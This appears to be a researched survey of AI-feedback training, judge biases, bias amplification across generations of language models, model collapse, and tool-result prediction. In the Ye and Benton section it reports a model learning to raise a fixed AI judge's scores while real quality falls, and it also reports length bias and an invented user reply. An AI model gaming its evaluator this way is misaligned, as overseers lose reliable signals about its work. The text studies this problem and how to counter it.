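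The researchers tested ten annotators. For all ten, scores agreed with human preferences more often than direct comparisons did, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. They then trained Qwen2-7B with feedback from the larger Qwen2-72B. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo judged each method better than the reference model, with the average response length in characters in brackets. RLOO is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

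| Method | Summaries | Helpful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human preferences | 67.2% (160) | 81.3% (275) | 77.9% (115) |
| Online DPO, AI preferences | 78.5% (207) | 89.8% (654) | 83.6% (45) |
| RLOO, AI scores | 80.2% (162) | 88.3% (379) | 84.6% (49) |
| Direct Advantage Regression, AI scores | 98.3% (250) | 92.7% (362) | 85.8% (51) |

The reinforcement learning methods that used scores needed only a fifth to a third as many annotations as the DAP methods that used comparisons. But RLOO and online DPO finished within two points of each other on every task, so scores seem to speed up learning more than they improve the final model. The larger gains of Direct Advantage Regression probably come in large part from its training rule.

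A trained reward model also produces scores, but it did worse than direct comparisons in the 2024 experiments. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge, and the resulting model beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of the time against OAIF. This is compatible with the Direct Advantage Regression finding, because the scores there came directly from a large language model.

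### The errors of an AI judge

A model trained on an AI judge's feedback can also learn the judge's errors. PaLM 2-L agreed with human preferences on only 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task, and Gemini Pro did about as well. If the annotator and the evaluator share a bias, the evaluator will score responses with that bias as better. The human ratings in the 2024 paper are therefore better evidence than Gemini Pro's win rates.

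Length is the clearest example. Guo and colleagues found that OAIF led to significantly longer responses, which both people and language models tend to prefer. When they grouped responses by length, online DPO still had the highest quality within each group, so length does not explain the whole advantage. In the Qwen2 experiments, online DPO's helpful answers were more than twice as long as offline DPO's, but its harmless answers were less than half as long. The judge's bias may depend on the task, since a brief refusal is often the safest answer to a harmful request.

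In early runs of OAIF, the model also tended to add an invented reply in which the user thanked it. The team stopped this by telling the annotator to treat such responses as unhelpful. A new instruction can correct a bias that someone has noticed, but other biases may remain, and they can build up if the model is later used to train other models.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, deal with this by retraining the judge as well. They cite the OAIF paper as an example of online training, though they use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B both wrote short stories and judged them. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert.

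When the judge stayed fixed, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, even with fresh responses. The model had learned to raise the judge's scores at the expense of quality. At its best, this training achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores.

Ye and Benton then collected the expert's written feedback on the model's latest stories at regular intervals and trained the judge on it. This achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and the full improvement with 3 times fewer. When the judge learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the stories began to worsen within 200 steps of each update. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research, and the method achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer judgments. Ye and Benton ran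 each method only once or twice and did not test with human experts, whose feedback may be less consistent than a language model's.

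## What happens when language models learn from language models

Guo and co-authors argue that when language models learn from other models' output, the process resembles the way people pass on a language, and that a small bias shared by the models can grow with each generation. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, a weak bias in individual learners may be enough to produce a feature found in nearly every human language.

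### How a small bias grows

Each learner in the argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it to a posterior after seeing data. Suppose a language follows either hypothesis A or hypothesis B, with prior probabilities of 60% and 40%. A speaker of A produces the symbol "a" 55% of the time and "b" otherwise, while a speaker of B does the reverse. Each learner hears one symbol, adopts a hypothesis and produces one symbol for the next learner.

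After hearing "a", a learner gives A a probability of

(0.6 × 0.55) / (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65

After hearing "b", a learner assigns A a probability of about 0.55. If learners sample from the posterior, a pupil of an A speaker adopts A 60.4% of the time and a pupil of a B speaker 59.4% of the time. The chain settles at 60% A, which is the prior. But if learners always pick the more likely hypothesis, they pick A whichever symbol they hear, so B disappears after one generation.

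More data weakens the effect. If each learner hears three symbols and picks the likelier hypothesis, three b's in a row are enough to make it choose B, and the chain spends about 90% of its time at A. For learners who sample, Chazelle and Wang (2016) show in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a slight, steady increase in the length of training can keep a language from drifting back to the prior.

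### The theory applied to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, assume learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis. In their theory, a hypothesis is whatever connects prompts to responses, such as an explicit rule or a habit of writing long answers. Each generation goes through the same three phases as in neural iterated learning, though the interacting phase can involve any task, not just a referential game. From m examples, a learner picks the hypothesis h that maximises

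(1/m) · log P₀(h) + the average of log p(d|h) over the examples

Here P₀(h) is the prior and p(d|h) is the probability of example d under hypothesis h. The prior favours the same hypotheses every time, while the examples reflect only what the last learner chose. The team uses a comparison with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method, to argue that the chain ends at a hypothesis whose prior is at least a local maximum. The task can change the outcome by ruling out some hypotheses.

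The number of examples matters here too. Suppose a speaker of B gives the next learner 20 symbols in the expected proportion, 11 b's and 9 a's. The learner still narrowly chooses A. With 22 b's and 18 a's, it chooses B. The proof needs enough examples to represent the previous learner's hypothesis, but with too many, the next learner copies that hypothesis. Ren and colleagues recognise that this slows the change, which can nearly stop in the two-hypothesis example.

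They connect the theory to language models through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Earlier researchers had argued that this approximates Bayesian updating.

### Three experiments on bias

In the first experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B had to work out which of five objects switch on a light. A rule marks each object as on, off or undetermined, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. In each generation, the model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and used it to make new examples for the next generation. Over the generations, the probabilities concentrated on a single rule. This happened faster at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

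The team then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction had nothing to do with the rule, but it made rules that marked the screen as "off" more likely. The team varied the strength of this bias across six versions of the prompt. When only one object in the original rule switched on the light, the probability of "screen: off" rose to 1 with five of the six prompts. When four objects switched it on, the examples gave stronger evidence and the bias grew less easily.

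Finally, the team added a check at the end of each generation. Either the model or a separate program tested the rule against the eight original examples, and the model then revised it. The target rule explained all eight and marked the screen as "off", so the bias now favoured the right answer. The table shows how often the final rule met both conditions.

| Check | GPT-3.5, older version | GPT-3.5, newer version | Claude 3 Haiku | Mixtral 8x7B |
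|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| By the model itself | 20% | 35% | 15% | – |
| By a separate program | 45% | 55% | 50% | 30% |

Without a check, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight examples, so ordinary errors had built up as well. Checking with the separate program raised the average to between 6.5 and 7.7. The team used only ten target rules, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the program gave the best results with every model.

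The second experiment used a bias that language models already have, a tendency to produce common words. The team had a model invent acronyms and counted an acronym as easy if it was also one of the 60,000 most common English words. The first generation started from 20 examples, and each generation wrote 20 more based on the previous 20. In other runs, the team kept every example in a growing pool and passed on only the hard ones or only the easy ones. The table shows the final share of easy acronyms.

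| Easy at the start | No filter | Only hard ones passed on | Only easy ones passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 76.3% |
| 20% | 93.5% | 25.0% | 100% |
| 30% | 92.5% | 45.0% | 98.8% |
| 40% | 97.5% | 33.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 99.0% |

Passing on only hard acronyms clearly limited the bias. Ren and colleagues also write that it left fewer easy acronyms than at the start, but their figures show this for only one of the five starting mixtures. Filters could also change the acronyms' length, which averaged 5.2 to 7.7 letters when the team favoured long, common words and 4.0 to 4.4 when it favoured short ones.

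In the third experiment, the team trained Llama 2 7B with OAIF rather than prompting it, counting each update as a generation and the annotator's judgment as the filter. The model's responses became much longer than those of the baseline model or a model trained with RLHF. Telling the annotator to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but a stricter instruction made them much less helpful.

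This is weaker evidence for the theory than the first two experiments, because the annotator's preference for long answers could have lengthened the responses even if the model had no such bias of its own.

### Whether language models behave like these learners

The theory predicts amplification only if models pick the most likely hypothesis. If they sample hypotheses instead, a chain just reproduces the prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on the sampling account and uses a very similar procedure to measure what models assume before they see any data. In the light experiment, the concentration on one rule supports Ren and colleagues, though other tasks and higher temperatures could give results closer to sampling.

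It may also be wrong to assume that language models have priors as people do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) avoids this assumption. It tracks a property of a text through repeated retellings and estimates where the chain is heading by looking for the value at which further retelling no longer changes that property.

Most research on iterated learning also assumes that all learners share the same biases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the effect of mixed biases as an open question. Ren and colleagues ran some chains with different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and still found amplification. But these models probably learned from similar text, so they may have started with the same biases.

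### Model collapse and human data

Amplification can also reduce variety. If two good hypotheses have nearly equal priors, learners that always pick the more likely one will lose the other. Ren and colleagues compare this with model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output hardly resembles the original data. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* gives an example in which a text about architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

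Collapse can happen without a biased prior. Suppose each model fits a bell curve to ten examples, then generates ten new ones for the next model. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 10% too low on average, so after ten generations the expected variance is about 35% of the original.

Smith, Kirby, Guo and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University responded to the collapse result in September 2024 with a one-page letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. One index lists it as *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*. In human language, communication preserves distinctions that copying alone would erase, so one possible remedy is to pass on only the model outputs that work for some task.

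Later evidence supports this kind of selection. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the work of Ren and colleagues from in-context learning to fine-tuning, with each generation handing on 50,000 passages. Without filtering, the compositionality of the text rose and then fell, but using a task to select outputs sustained it. The paper attributes the fall to pressure to compress the text without any need to communicate.

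Keeping human data also helps. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer reran the simulations of Shumailov and colleagues and found that the models collapsed when new synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data. In May 2026, researchers at King's College London and two other institutions reported that a single real data point prevented collapse, however much synthetic data surrounded it (described in Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*). They proved this for statistical models much simpler than chatbots, and a model that avoids total collapse could still get worse.

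It is less clear that old data prevents bias from growing. *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop* reports that preserving or accumulating earlier data reduced both problems in GPT-2, and that a different set of neurons was responsible for each. But in the acronym experiment, the final average was 84% easy acronyms when examples were drawn at random from the whole pool, including the originals, and 85% when each generation was given only the previous generation's output. The originals were a shrinking share of that pool, so a fixed share of human data might have limited the bias more.

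People may also need to stay involved as users. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that content passed repeatedly through language models gradually adapts to the models' preferences instead of people's, so it studies people and models developing an artificial language together.

### Predicting the result of a tool call

In the light experiment, a separate program was a better check than the model itself. But an agent can't always test an action before choosing it. If it makes eight payments to find out which works, the money may leave the account eight times. In the Cohere paper, Guo and colleagues instead train a language model to predict the result of a tool call before making the call.

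The training method, dynamics modelling, teaches a model to predict what its tool calls will return, in addition to ordinary training on tool use. The model first learns from logs of past calls and their results, including failures. During reinforcement learning, it makes two calls for each request, receives a reward for correct ones and learns to predict what the tools returned. Guo and colleagues argue that decades of software logs are a largely unused source of data for this training.

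When the model is in use, self-verification sampling has three steps:

1. Write several possible tool calls for the same request.
2. Predict the result of each one without running it.
3. Run only the call with the highest predicted chance of success.

The team tested Cohere's Command R7B on the second version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for choosing and writing tool calls. The model had to predict messages from the benchmark's checker, so to choose a call it only needed to predict whether the call would pass. After the first stage of training, it predicted this correctly 93.6% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct about 71% of the time.

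Learning to predict results also improved the model's tool calls. Overall success rose from 66.5% to 73.9% after the first stage, and from 80.2% to 86.7% after reinforcement learning. The largest early gain came on requests that none of the available tools could meet, where the model correctly made no call 76.3% of the time instead of 58.1%. On a much smaller set of requests that needed a tool, its score fell from 70.7% to 63.4%, so some of the gain may come from the model making fewer calls.

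The final model scored higher than GPT-4o's 82.1%, but the comparison isn't even. The team trained its model on 80% of the benchmark's prompts and tested it on the remaining 20%, while GPT-4o was tested on all of them.

Self-verification sampling raised the success rate further, from 84.3% with one randomly sampled call to 88.2% with eight candidates. Using 64 candidates raised it only to 88.4%. The model also became more consistent: the chance that eight separate attempts at a request would all succeed rose from 75.6% to 86.1% when it chose each attempt from eight candidates.

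The team then let the model refuse a request if no candidate had a predicted chance of success above 92%. With 64 candidates, it refused 13.3% of requests, and about 94.5% of its remaining calls were correct. Wrong calls therefore fell from roughly 12% of all requests to 5%, but correct calls also fell, from 88% to 82%. That trade could suit payments better than tasks where a mistake is easy to undo.

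Guo and colleagues found that the model often predicted failure for calls that would have worked, and suggested training it on more failed examples. They tested only single requests, but many agents take a long series of actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models used to simulate an environment invent details, contradict themselves and drift further from reality over long sequences. A model that relies on its own predictions for many steps could therefore accumulate errors, much like a chain of models learning from one another.

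### Guo's stated interests

On the undated Twine profile, Guo claims to specialise in "human-AI co-evolution and AI self-improvement". The profile describes the DeepMind research as developing methods for self-improvement and lists cultural evolution in the era of generative AI among recent projects. It does not explain what Guo means by co-evolution or how far self-improvement should go. Guo has made no known public statement on AI risk or governance.
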